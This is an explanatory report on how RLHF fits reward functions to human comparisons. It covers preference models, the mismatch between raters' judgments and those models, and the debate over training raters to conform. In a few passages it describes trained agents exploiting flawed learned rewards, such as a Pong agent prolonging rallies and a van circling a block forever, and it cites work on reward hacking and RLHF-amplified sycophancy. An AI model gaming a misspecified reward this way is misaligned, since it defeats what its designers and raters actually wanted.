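# Training human raters to fit the assumptions of reward learning

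## How algorithms learn a reward from human judgments

Reward learning estimates a reward function, a rule that gives outcomes numerical scores, from people's judgments or behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot write the rule themselves. For example, it is hard to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect such judgments, fit a reward function to them, and train a system to score well on that function. This report calls the people who give the judgments raters; many sources call them annotators or labelers.

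Turning a rater's answer into a number requires an assumption about how people choose. If raters choose differently, the fitted reward function can misrepresent what they value. Designers usually respond by looking for a better assumption, but they can also use instructions, lessons, question wording and screen design to make raters' answers fit the existing assumption more closely.

### From a choice to a trained system

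In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters pairs of one- to two-second video clips, called segments, of a simulated robot moving or an Atari game in play. The rater picked the better clip, declared a tie, or pressed "can't tell". The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the "can't tell" answers. A neural network then learned to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour so that preferred clips had higher totals, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot or game player to collect as much predicted reward as possible.

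These activities ran at the same time, so new behaviour supplied new clips and new answers corrected the reward. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. With 700 comparisons, the method performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of robot tasks, and 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips.

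For language models, raters compare two or more pieces of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps: raters rank outputs, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, a reward model learns to reproduce the resulting rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Raters often use a five- or eight-point scale to mark how much better one answer is. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers have commonly reduced these marks to which answer won before fitting a model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, but they still need an assumption about how people choose.

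### The preference model and the loss

The formula that connects rewards to choices is the preference model. Most RLHF work uses the same one:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(score of A − score of B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The better option's chance rises to 73 percent with a gap of 1, 88 percent with a gap of 2, and more than 99 percent with a gap of 5. The formula therefore describes a judge who rarely gets a large difference wrong but comes close to guessing on a small one.

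Statisticians call this formula the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Economists and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and machine-learning papers call it Boltzmann choice. The Elo rating in chess is closely related, and uses the difference between two players' points to calculate one's chance of beating the other. In the 2025 version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert starts from a positive "strength" for each option and sets A's chance of winning to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score and dividing through gives the logistic form. The formula is still in ordinary use. For example, *RENEW* (2026) applies it to human comparisons to correct a learned simulator of the world.

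The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between two options' scores. Adding ten points to every option changes no prediction, so raters' answers cannot determine where zero lies. The formula also assumes a particular curve relating that gap to the predicted probability. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula as a special case of a more general one, and the derivation requires the difference in quality to follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution with its spread set to one. Christiano and colleagues had already found that the plain version overestimates raters' reliability, because raters sometimes make mistakes however obvious the answer. To account for this, they added a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95 percent.

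To fit the reward function, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded answers least surprising. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [ m(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + m(B) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the rater chose A, m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. If the current scores give A a 73 percent chance of being chosen, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B. Always predicting 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 per comparison, which is a useful baseline for experiments that report this loss. Minimising the loss amounts to maximising the likelihood of the raters' answers.

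*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that this loss is "under-specified" until someone decides what the probability depends on. The logistic curve takes two segment scores, so a designer must still choose how to score a segment. The usual choice is partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best ones available.

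Some errors in the preference model are harmless. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model for language need only put the options in the right order. That order can survive if raters follow a somewhat steeper or flatter curve than the logistic one, but it may not if they judge by a different quantity from the one in the formula.

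### Why answers alone do not reveal the reward

Suppose raters pick A over B in 80 cases out of 100. Under the plain logistic model, A's score exceeds B's by about 1.4. If a tenth of the answers are random, the gap rises to about 1.6. If the raters misread the instructions and picked the option they judged worse, the gap is minus 1.4 and B is the better one. The answers are the same in all three cases, so collecting more of them from the same raters on the same pair would not help distinguish the cases.

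Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They split a person into two parts, a reward function and a "planner", meaning whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, with all its biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. The proof that any reward function fits any behaviour takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward altogether and produce the observed behaviour regardless. They then give three absurd accounts that fit a person perfectly:

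- The person values exactly the actions they take, and picks the most rewarding action at every step.
- The person disvalues exactly those actions, and picks the least rewarding action at every step.
- The person values nothing and acts from fixed habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't find the right account by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do when theories fit the data equally well. A realistic description of a human being, with particular values and biases, is complicated, while the three absurd accounts are little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing the sign of both the values and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of a description. The argument is partly informal, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions",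 which observation cannot supply.

Such an assumption makes the problem tractable. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knew both a person's behaviour and how that person departs from rationality could deduce the person's preferences. In RLHF, the preference model describes how raters depart from rationality. It is a small, explicit planner, and the learned reward function is only as good as that description.

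### What designers can do about a mismatch

A mismatch between the preference model and how people actually choose is called misspecification. Designers can respond in three ways, which they can combine.

Researchers can change the preference model. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes a strong case for this. An algorithm that wrongly assumes people are rational can end up with a worse estimate than it had before seeing any data. With a correct model of a person's irrationality, it can learn extra information from their errors, because those errors also depend on what the person wants. But researchers keep finding more factors that the model might need to include. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that raters' answers depend on what they believe the system in training can do, and proposed a preference model with a term for those beliefs.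 Knox and colleagues proposed a new model too, but still expected people to deviate from any simple one.

Researchers can filter the data. Knox and colleagues dropped participants who did badly on a comprehension test, along with anyone who preferred a clip in which a delivery van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. That sort of filter is hard to object to, but on contested questions filtering can change the verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the more consistent half of raters scored the harmfulness of prompts about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Whether the filtered data would train a better reward model is still an open question.

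Designers can instead change how people answer. Knox and colleagues suggested in 2022 that designers might use the interface to "nudge humans to conform" to a chosen model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, takes up the idea and gives two reasons for it. First, no preference model fits human answers exactly, since people differ from one another in ways that are hard to model. Second, even a model that described human choice perfectly might be a worse basis for an algorithm than one that allowed simpler computation, needed fewer comparisons or came with mathematical guarantees. The aim is higher conformance, meaning the preference model predicts the raters' answers better.

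The means of raising conformance run from a line of text to a course of lessons:

- Written instructions. The contractors who judged robot clips for Christiano and colleagues read: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Those who judged Atari games also read that they should disregard how the player had got into its situation. Whatever the purpose of these rules, they steer raters towards the quantity that the formula adds up, the rewards inside the clip.
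- Lessons with practice and feedback. An instructor, or a program, teaches raters a rule for comparing options, works through an example and corrects their attempts before the real questions begin.
- Question wording. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves the standard to the rater, while a question about immediate outcomes or about the quality of the decisions supplies one.
- Displayed information. The screen can show raters figures that bear on the choice, or tell them what the system in training can do.
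- Screening. Designers can admit or keep only those raters who pass a test, agree with one another, or match answers the designers wrote in advance. This raises conformance by changing who answers, without teaching anyone anything, and it shades into filtering.

### Values and their expression

The case for training raters to suit an algorithm depends on a distinction between what people value and how they express it. Without that distinction, the training could look like a way of getting the answers researchers want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that they seek to change only how people use their reward function when they state a preference, not the reward function itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first the planner and the second the reward.

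A rater might compare two short scenes, one in which a person buys a lottery ticket and wins, and another in which a person keeps the money. The rater picks the win if asked which outcome is better, but may well pick keeping the money if asked which decision is better, because the ticket was a bad bet. The rater wants money just as much in both cases. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can give either kind of answer, and that training or the interface can influence which one they give. If so, telling raters which kind the algorithm needs removes an ambiguity without changing their values.

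Training can change how raters express their values, or it can change the values themselves. These effects are easiest to distinguish in an experiment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the reward function of a simple game, so they could compare the answers with a known standard. Ordinary RLHF has no such standard, so when raters' answers change after a lesson, the answers alone don't show which effect the lesson had.

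Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The distinction assumes that a rater has a settled preference before being asked, but decades of survey research suggest that people often form one on the spot or answer without having one. One rater in their data scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded request for much the same thing 0. In one of their two datasets, the typical rater gave clearly different scores to more than half of the near-identical pairs they had judged. They also examined 44 cases in which a rater scored identical material inconsistently, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 57 percent of them. That figure doesn't apply to ratings in general, because they had selected these cases for their inconsistency.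 They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad response, do draw on stable preferences. They reject the standard reply that a richer model of noise could account for the rest, arguing that no such model can distinguish a weak preference from a missing one.

Even when raters' preferences are stable, it can be hard to tell whether training clears up a misunderstanding or overrules their views. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practically usable to a third. A guideline that adopts the first meaning might correct the other two raters or overrule them. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) see a good deal of overruling in current practice, where raters learn in advance how to interpret good behaviour and developers filter or collapse the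 disagreement that remains.

How much this matters depends on why the raters are there, and Coyne describes three possibilities. Raters may apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then the purpose of training is to teach them to answer as the designers would. They may instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Teaching can make their evidence about a fact more accurate, but it can distort their evidence about a community's views, as coaching respondents distorts a poll. Or they may share authority as representatives of the public, and then a designer who teaches them what to prefer takes back the decision they were there to make.

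## What goes wrong when raters and the preference model differ

A rater who compares two segments might judge each by the rewards collected in it, the position in which it ends, or the quality of its decisions. Each way of judging has its own preference model. All three models put a score for each segment into the same logistic formula and differ only in how they calculate the score. If raters judge in one way and the program uses the preference model for another, the program can learn rewards that the raters would reject.

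### Three ways to score a segment

The definitions need two quantities besides reward. V(s), the value of a state s, is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the total from taking action a in state s and then behaving as well as possible. Where chance plays a part, both are averages over what might happen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use these three scores:

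- Partial return = the sum of the rewards in the segment
- Change in expected return = partial return + V(end state) − V(start state)
- Regret = the sum, over every action in the segment, of V(s) − Q(s, a)

Higher values are better for partial return and change in expected return, and lower values are better for regret. An action has zero regret if it is the best one available and positive regret otherwise.

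Regret and change in expected return differ only in sign in a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome. Q(s, a) is then the reward for the action plus the value of the next state. When we add up the regret over a segment, the values of the states in between cancel, leaving V(start) − partial return − V(end), which is the negative of the change in expected return.

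The two scores differ when chance affects the outcome. Change in expected return depends on what actually happened, while regret averages over what could have happened, so luck doesn't affect it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery game in which a van that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel, chosen at random. One exit has a sheep on it, and hitting it loses 50 points and ends the trip. If entering the tunnel was a bad decision, a lucky exit next to the goal raises the change in expected return but does not change the regret.

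### A worked example

Suppose a van is four moves from a goal worth 50 points. Each move subtracts 1 point, and each coin adds 1 point and can be collected only once. On path A, the van makes three moves, collects two coins and ends five moves from the goal. On path B, it makes three moves straight towards the goal and ends one move away. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 4 = 46.

| | Partial return | Value of end state | Change in expected return | Regret |
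|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 5 = 45 | −1 + 45 − 46 = −2 | 2 |
| Path B | −3 | 50 − 1 = 49 | −3 + 49 − 46 = 0 | 0 |

Path A's partial return is 2 points higher than path B's, so the partial-return model gives path A an 88 percent chance of being preferred. Path A also has 2 points more regret, so the regret model gives it a 12 percent chance.

Now suppose raters follow the regret model and choose path B 88 percent of the time, but the program assumes partial return. The program looks for rewards that make B's total 2 points higher than A's. Both paths have three moves, so the penalty for moving cancels and only the coins can explain the gap. A program that can assign rewards only to moves, coins and the goal will give each coin a reward of −1 and so learn to avoid coins, even though the raters liked the coins and disliked the detour.

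The opposite mistake occurs if raters follow partial return and choose path A 88 percent of the time, but the program uses the regret model. The program then infers that A is the better decision by 2 points. If the value of the goal and the penalty for a move are already fixed, the program must raise the value of a coin from 1 to 3 to fit this result. An agent trained on that reward would take the detour and score 44 points instead of 46 by the raters' own standard.

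In 2022, Knox and colleagues simulated both kinds of mismatch on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks. Each preference model worked best on answers that followed it. When the models did not match, assuming partial return for answers based on regret did less damage than assuming regret for answers based on partial return. Partial return therefore seems to be the safer assumption when a mismatch is possible, even though it describes people less well.

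### Which model describes people better

The evidence about people comes from the same 2022 study. Participants recruited online learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards described as dollars gained or lost, and practiced steering the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out, so it was a fairly tough test for the regret model. After filtering out people who seemed to have misunderstood the game, they kept 1,812 answers from 50 of the 143 participants.

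The regret model predicted the answers better, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for always predicting 50 percent. The difference between the two models is modest, since the regret model gave the participants' actual answers about a 56 percent chance and the partial-return model about 54 percent. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so these figures don't show how well either model would do on ordinary comparisons.

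A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start state, the rewards and the end state, reached a loss of 0.55. After fitting, the value of the end state counted almost as much as the rewards in the segment, and the value of the start state counted about half as much. So participants looked beyond the segment but did not follow regret exactly. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not help. Because the game was deterministic, we can't tell from this study whether people judge by regret or by change in expected return.

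Knox and colleagues also split the answers into training sets of different sizes, learned rewards from each set, and tested the resulting behaviour. With about 90 answers or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. Both models always led to near-optimal driving when they had about 180 answers or more. In this game, the regret model mainly reduced the number of answers needed.

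Even so, *SP3O* (2026) describes partial return as the assumption in most existing work. It proposes a score between partial return and regret that accounts for the future but requires less knowledge of how the environment works.

### Why the wrong assumption often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why systems trained on the partial-return assumption work so well if people don't judge that way. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number for each action in a segment, and the program fits those numbers to the raters' answers. The numbers are rewards if raters judge by partial return, but if raters judge by regret, they are the optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the regret of the action with its sign reversed.

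In the van example, each move on path B has an advantage of 0. If path A consists of two moves away from the goal, each onto a coin, and one move back, its advantages are −1, −1 and 0. A program that can give a separate number to every move in every place can learn these values, so it doesn't need to treat coins as bad to fit the raters' answers.

An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still learns the best behaviour. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no plan can total more than 0, and only a plan of best actions totals exactly 0. Learning may also become easier, because the agent finds out at once whether an action was good instead of waiting until it reaches the goal. In simulated tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, even when the advantages were estimates. The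 talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* extends the explanation to language models, with the hypothesis that their raters already judge by regret.

The guarantee holds only if the best action in every state scores exactly 0, and estimates from a limited number of answers won't be that exact. If the errors let a van score +0.1 each time it drives round a block, it will circle forever, because each lap adds to its total. If every possible loop scores slightly below 0, the van will instead end the task as soon as it can, even where carrying on would be better. Knox and colleagues compared this use of the advantages with picking the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop's score correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. They warn against treating the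 result as a reason to trust the partial-return model.

Advantages can also change when the environment does, even if the rewards stay the same. If a road closes, the advantage of turning left at a certain corner may change completely, while the reward is still -1 for each move and 50 for reaching the goal. An agent that has learned only the advantages can't work out the new best route from them.

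### Why some segments must end early

Partial return has another weakness even if raters follow the model perfectly. Suppose we add 2 points to the reward for every move in the van example. Both three-move paths gain 6 points, so the gap between them stays the same, and so does every predicted answer. But each move now adds 1 point instead of subtracting 1, so the van does best by driving indefinitely and never reaching the goal. Comparisons between segments with the same number of moves can't distinguish these two reward functions, however many answers the raters give.

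The reward is then not identifiable, meaning that the answers don't contain enough information to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. This problem arises in tasks where the agent's actions affect when the task ends. If every attempt lasts equally long, adding a constant to the reward changes the total for every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same. Regret-based answers avoid the problem too, because changing which actions are best also changes which segments have low regret.

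One remedy is to include segments in which the task ends early. Suppose one van reaches the goal on its first move and then does nothing for two steps, while another reaches it on its third move. With the true rewards, their totals are 49 and 47, and the partial-return model gives the quicker van an 88 percent chance of being preferred. With 2 points added to each move, the totals are 51 and 53, and the chance falls to 12 percent. The raters' answers can now rule out the wrong reward function, because the program fixes the reward at zero once the task has ended, and the 2 points are therefore added once in the first segment and three times in the second.

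In the 2022 study, whether the answers included early endings mattered more than the choice between the two models. Knox and colleagues scored driving on a scale where random moves earn 0 and the best possible driving earns 1. Their first 1,437 answers included no early endings. With these, the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. The researchers then collected a second batch specifically to help the partial-return model, and it reached near-optimal driving on the full data. When they removed only the pairs with early endings, its score fell back to −12.7.

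The remedy assumes that raters also assign no value to the time after the task ends. But a rater would value that time if they thought a van with nothing left to deliver could start another paid job. Other researchers have rescaled the learned rewards or made every attempt the same length. Knox and colleagues point out that these methods also make assumptions about what people want, which the researchers who use them have not discussed.

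### What a lottery ticket can reveal

Judgments by partial return and by regret each contain information that the other lacks, although partial return has so far looked like the poorer way to judge. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1 in 100 chance of winning $100. The average prize is $1, so buying a ticket loses $1 on average. A rater who judges by partial return ranks winning first, keeping the money second and losing third. A rater who judges by regret ranks keeping the money first, with winning and losing tied behind it, because both followed from the same bad decision.

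The partial-return ranking puts winning above losing, but it can't be used to decide whether to buy a ticket, because it would be the same if the prize were $300 and a ticket gained $1 on average. With that prize, the regret ranking would move both purchases ahead of keeping the money, but it would never put winning above losing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest that designers might collect both kinds of answer on purpose and have the program learn from both together.

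Knox and colleagues use a similar gamble to prove that learning from partial-return preferences can fail even with unlimited data. An agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble that is equally likely to lose 10 points or win a positive amount. It should play safe if the win is worth 9 points and gamble if it is worth 11, but raters who compare outcomes by partial return and never make mistakes give the same ranking in both cases. In simulated tasks with an even chance of winning 1,000 points or losing 50, learning from partial-return answers never led to near-optimal behaviour, while learning from regret-based answers always did.

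Raters who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. Under the logistic formula, they choose the win over the safe option more often as the win grows, so the program can estimate how much the win is worth from how often they choose it. Training people to apply partial return with perfect consistency could therefore remove information that the program needs. Knox and colleagues call relying on errors to follow exactly the assumed pattern an undesirable crutch.

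Knox and colleagues prove that when raters judge segments by regret, unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments always reveal the best behaviour. Segments made up entirely of best actions have zero regret, so they rank highest, and together they show which actions are best in every state. The proof assumes that raters can recognise the best action. People often can't, and one reason for building AI systems is to find better decisions than people would.

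### Raters with mistaken beliefs

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when raters misunderstand the environment. A robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. One rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers a path that heads left. Suppose a program is built on the assumption that raters choose by regret, and it correctly models the edge as a wall. It can fit this choice only by assigning a large reward to moving left at the edge, even though the rater just wants the robot to reach the treasure quickly.

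Marklund and Van Roy propose a fourth score, the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + the rater's own estimate of the end state's value

This closely resembles change in expected return, except that the estimate may be wrong. The program learns two functions from the answers, one for the rater's rewards and one for their expectations. In the robot example, the false belief becomes a high value at the left edge in the expectations function, and the reward function still records only that the rater wants the treasure.

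Their main theorem gives conditions under which this separation succeeds. A reward function must be able to express the rater's goals, and the rater must prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The rater must also expect the effects of any segment to fade in the long run, an assumption that is hard to accept for choices with permanent consequences. Under these conditions, if a pair of functions reproduces the rater's preferences between segments, its reward function matches the rater's goals, whatever the rater believes about the environment.

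The table shows when a program would recover the rater's goals from unlimited data, according to Marklund and Van Roy. It covers tasks that continue indefinitely, where the problem of the added constant does not arise. The regret rows apply to a program that knows how the environment works.

| How the rater judges | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
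|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, but no assumption works for a rater who judges by regret and misunderstands the environment. Teaching this rater to apply regret more carefully would not help, because the error is in the rater's beliefs about the environment.

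Marklund and Van Roy have tested the method only on simulated raters. In a grid of 25 squares, two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner but disagreed about whether it could pass through walls. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to cut the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale. It learned faster when both segments in a pair ended on the same square, since the rater's expectations then cancel out. Designers can therefore reduce the effect of mistaken beliefs by choosing which segments to compare, without changing the raters or the preference model.

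### Single answers and long tasks

Most chatbot raters read one prompt and compare two answers. Each answer counts as a segment with a single action. If the exchange ends there, no later rewards follow, and the value of the starting state cancels because both answers start from the same prompt. Partial return and regret therefore rank the answers in the same order.

But conversations often continue, and a rater may think about where an answer leads. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a trip without giving dates. In one answer, the chatbot guesses the dates and gives a full plan. In the other, it asks when the user wants to travel. A rater who judges the immediate result may prefer the plan, while one who judges whether the chatbot made a good decision may prefer the question.

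The usual training method hides this difference. It gives each answer one score and trains the chatbot to maximize the score of its next answer, without counting later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that the calculation is the same whether developers interpret the score as a reward or as an advantage, but the interpretation affects whether the method makes sense. If raters judge by regret, the highest-scoring answer is also the best one for the conversation as a whole, but if they judge by immediate reward, the method leaves out everything that follows. Those raters' choices also don't show how much later turns should count, because the partial return of a single action is the same however heavily the rater discounts the future.

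The difference matters in long tasks because a system that acts over many steps has to weigh present rewards against later ones. Developers who want to add up scores over a whole task need to know whether raters were judging rewards or decisions. If the scores are really advantages, small errors in them can again teach the system to stop too early or to keep going needlessly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore expect their attempts to train raters towards a chosen preference model to be most useful for language models that work on longer tasks.

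Comparing whole attempts can also remove the difference. If two attempts begin in the same state, both run to the end and involve no chance, then partial return, regret and change in expected return all give the same ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated raters who compare whole attempts, because partial-return judgments of short segments do not match those of real people. However, comparing whole attempts makes it harder for the program to identify which moments made one attempt better than the other.

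## Theory on whether the person or the algorithm should adapt

Theorists who study mismatches between people and algorithms' models of them have mostly looked at changing the model. Much of their work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from a person's actions, such as the route they take, instead of from comparisons. The model of the person can be misspecified there too.

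### The case for a better model

Assuming the wrong model of a person can do more harm to reward learning than the human errors the model leaves out. In one example from *Human irrationality*, a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning range. A program that assumes the person plans far ahead infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. Some biases make a person harder to learn from than others, even when the program models the bias correctly, but these differences were much smaller than the damage from assuming the wrong model.

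Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a condition under which a more accurate model comes with a better guarantee:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average gap between actual and assumed behaviour

The gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Halving it halves the limit on the error. The constant c is larger when the likelihood of the person's actions falls faster as the parameters move away from the best fit. The condition is roughly that, as a reward rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. Some simple navigation problems don't meet this condition, but in grid tasks and a lunar-landing game, small gaps did lead to small errors.

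The formula does not depend on whether the person or the algorithm adapts. Training that halved the gap would lower the limit as much as a new model that halved it, as long as the trained people still met the condition.

An algorithm can also learn the link between behaviour and reward from examples. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, without any theory of how people act. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. The arm that learned from them closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for an arm trained on the true reward.

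This method needs tasks whose rewards researchers already know. The main experiments used 1,280 such tasks, each with 100 simulated demonstrations. The method also assumes that people behave the same way in training and in use, so teaching them a new habit in between would undermine it. However, it coped much better with demonstrators who were consistently wrong than with erratic ones. For example, a demonstrator who always reached for the mirror image of the goal still revealed where the goal was. Raters may therefore not need to follow an ideal rule, as long as they follow some rule consistently and the program can learn it.

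### The case for changing people

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error, since a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. If better models can't eliminate the error, changing how people behave might reduce it further.

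According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a model that allows for different types of rater needs rankings of three or more answers, because it can't identify those types from pairwise comparisons. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more detailed description of the answers doesn't always help either. Suppose three raters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The logistic formula then requires A to score 0.69 more than B, B to score 0.69 more than C, and C to score 0.69 more than A, which is impossible.

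A reward model that can't distinguish some of these answers avoids the contradiction but misses real differences in quality. Distinguishing more answers captures those differences but exposes more contradictions. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. Training the raters could also remove the contradiction, but only if at least one of them changed their ranking.

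One reason Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give for changing people is that it can simplify computation. A program that uses regret must usually work out the best possible behaviour under its estimated rewards, and repeat the calculation whenever those estimates change. Using partial return avoids this work. Another reason is that the proof that regret-based answers always reveal the best behaviour applies only to people who judge by regret, and teaching people to do so is a way of making that assumption true.

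Training raters to fit the model could greatly reduce the data needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that ranking n options takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log n if people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but proportional to n² if they depart from it. For 1,000 options, ignoring constants, that is roughly 7,000 comparisons against a million. The tolerable departure shrinks as the number of options grows, so training would have to remove almost all of the mismatch to get the full reduction.

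### How much harm a small gap can do

Hong and colleagues also prove an opposing result. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a reward function very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by adjusting their behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

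Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less reassured, objecting that Hong and colleagues measure error by numerical distance, which is a poor guide to decisions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any decision, while a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its exact opposite but leads to opposite behaviour. They instead use a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0 means that two reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically. They prove that if the program is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

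Suppose, for example, that a person's reward function gives 9 points for entering a room and a penalty of 10 points for leaving it on the next move. If the person discounts rewards by 10 percent per move, the penalty is worth 9 points at the time of entering. The reward and penalty cancel, so neither affects the person's behaviour or can be detected from it. A program that assumes a 5 percent discount would value the same detour at −0.5 points, or −500 if both amounts were a thousand times larger.

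These are worst cases. The kind of mismatch matters at least as much as its size, and other kinds do little damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who behave as if their reward function were slightly different from their real one. The learned reward then works about as well in new settings as the person does. If people differ from the program's assumptions only in being more or less random, the learned reward is a rescaled version of the true one.

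A program can also learn the wrong lesson from comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in which raters on balance favour one pair, as measured by the log-odds of their choices, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are higher on average for the other pair.

If some error is inevitable, designers can still lean towards the less harmful kind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person had. For example, a shopper might buy a product in flashy packaging because they had no way to judge a cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, the robot infers nearly the opposite of the true reward, but other mistakes are much less harmful.

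### Literal and pedagogic people

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which way to err when a robot doesn't know whether a person is trying to teach it. They define two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- The literal human, H0, simply pursues the objective.
- The literal robot, R0, infers the objective on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human, H1, chooses actions that will inform the literal robot.
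- The pedagogic robot, R1, infers the objective on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

Suppose a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. Both routes are equally good. If grass is allowed, the literal human picks a route at random, while the pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both humans use the pavement. A robot that starts with even odds on whether grass is allowed ends up with the following beliefs.

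| Route shown | Literal robot's belief that grass is allowed | Pedagogic robot's belief that grass is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 100% | 100% |
| Pavement | 33% | 0% |

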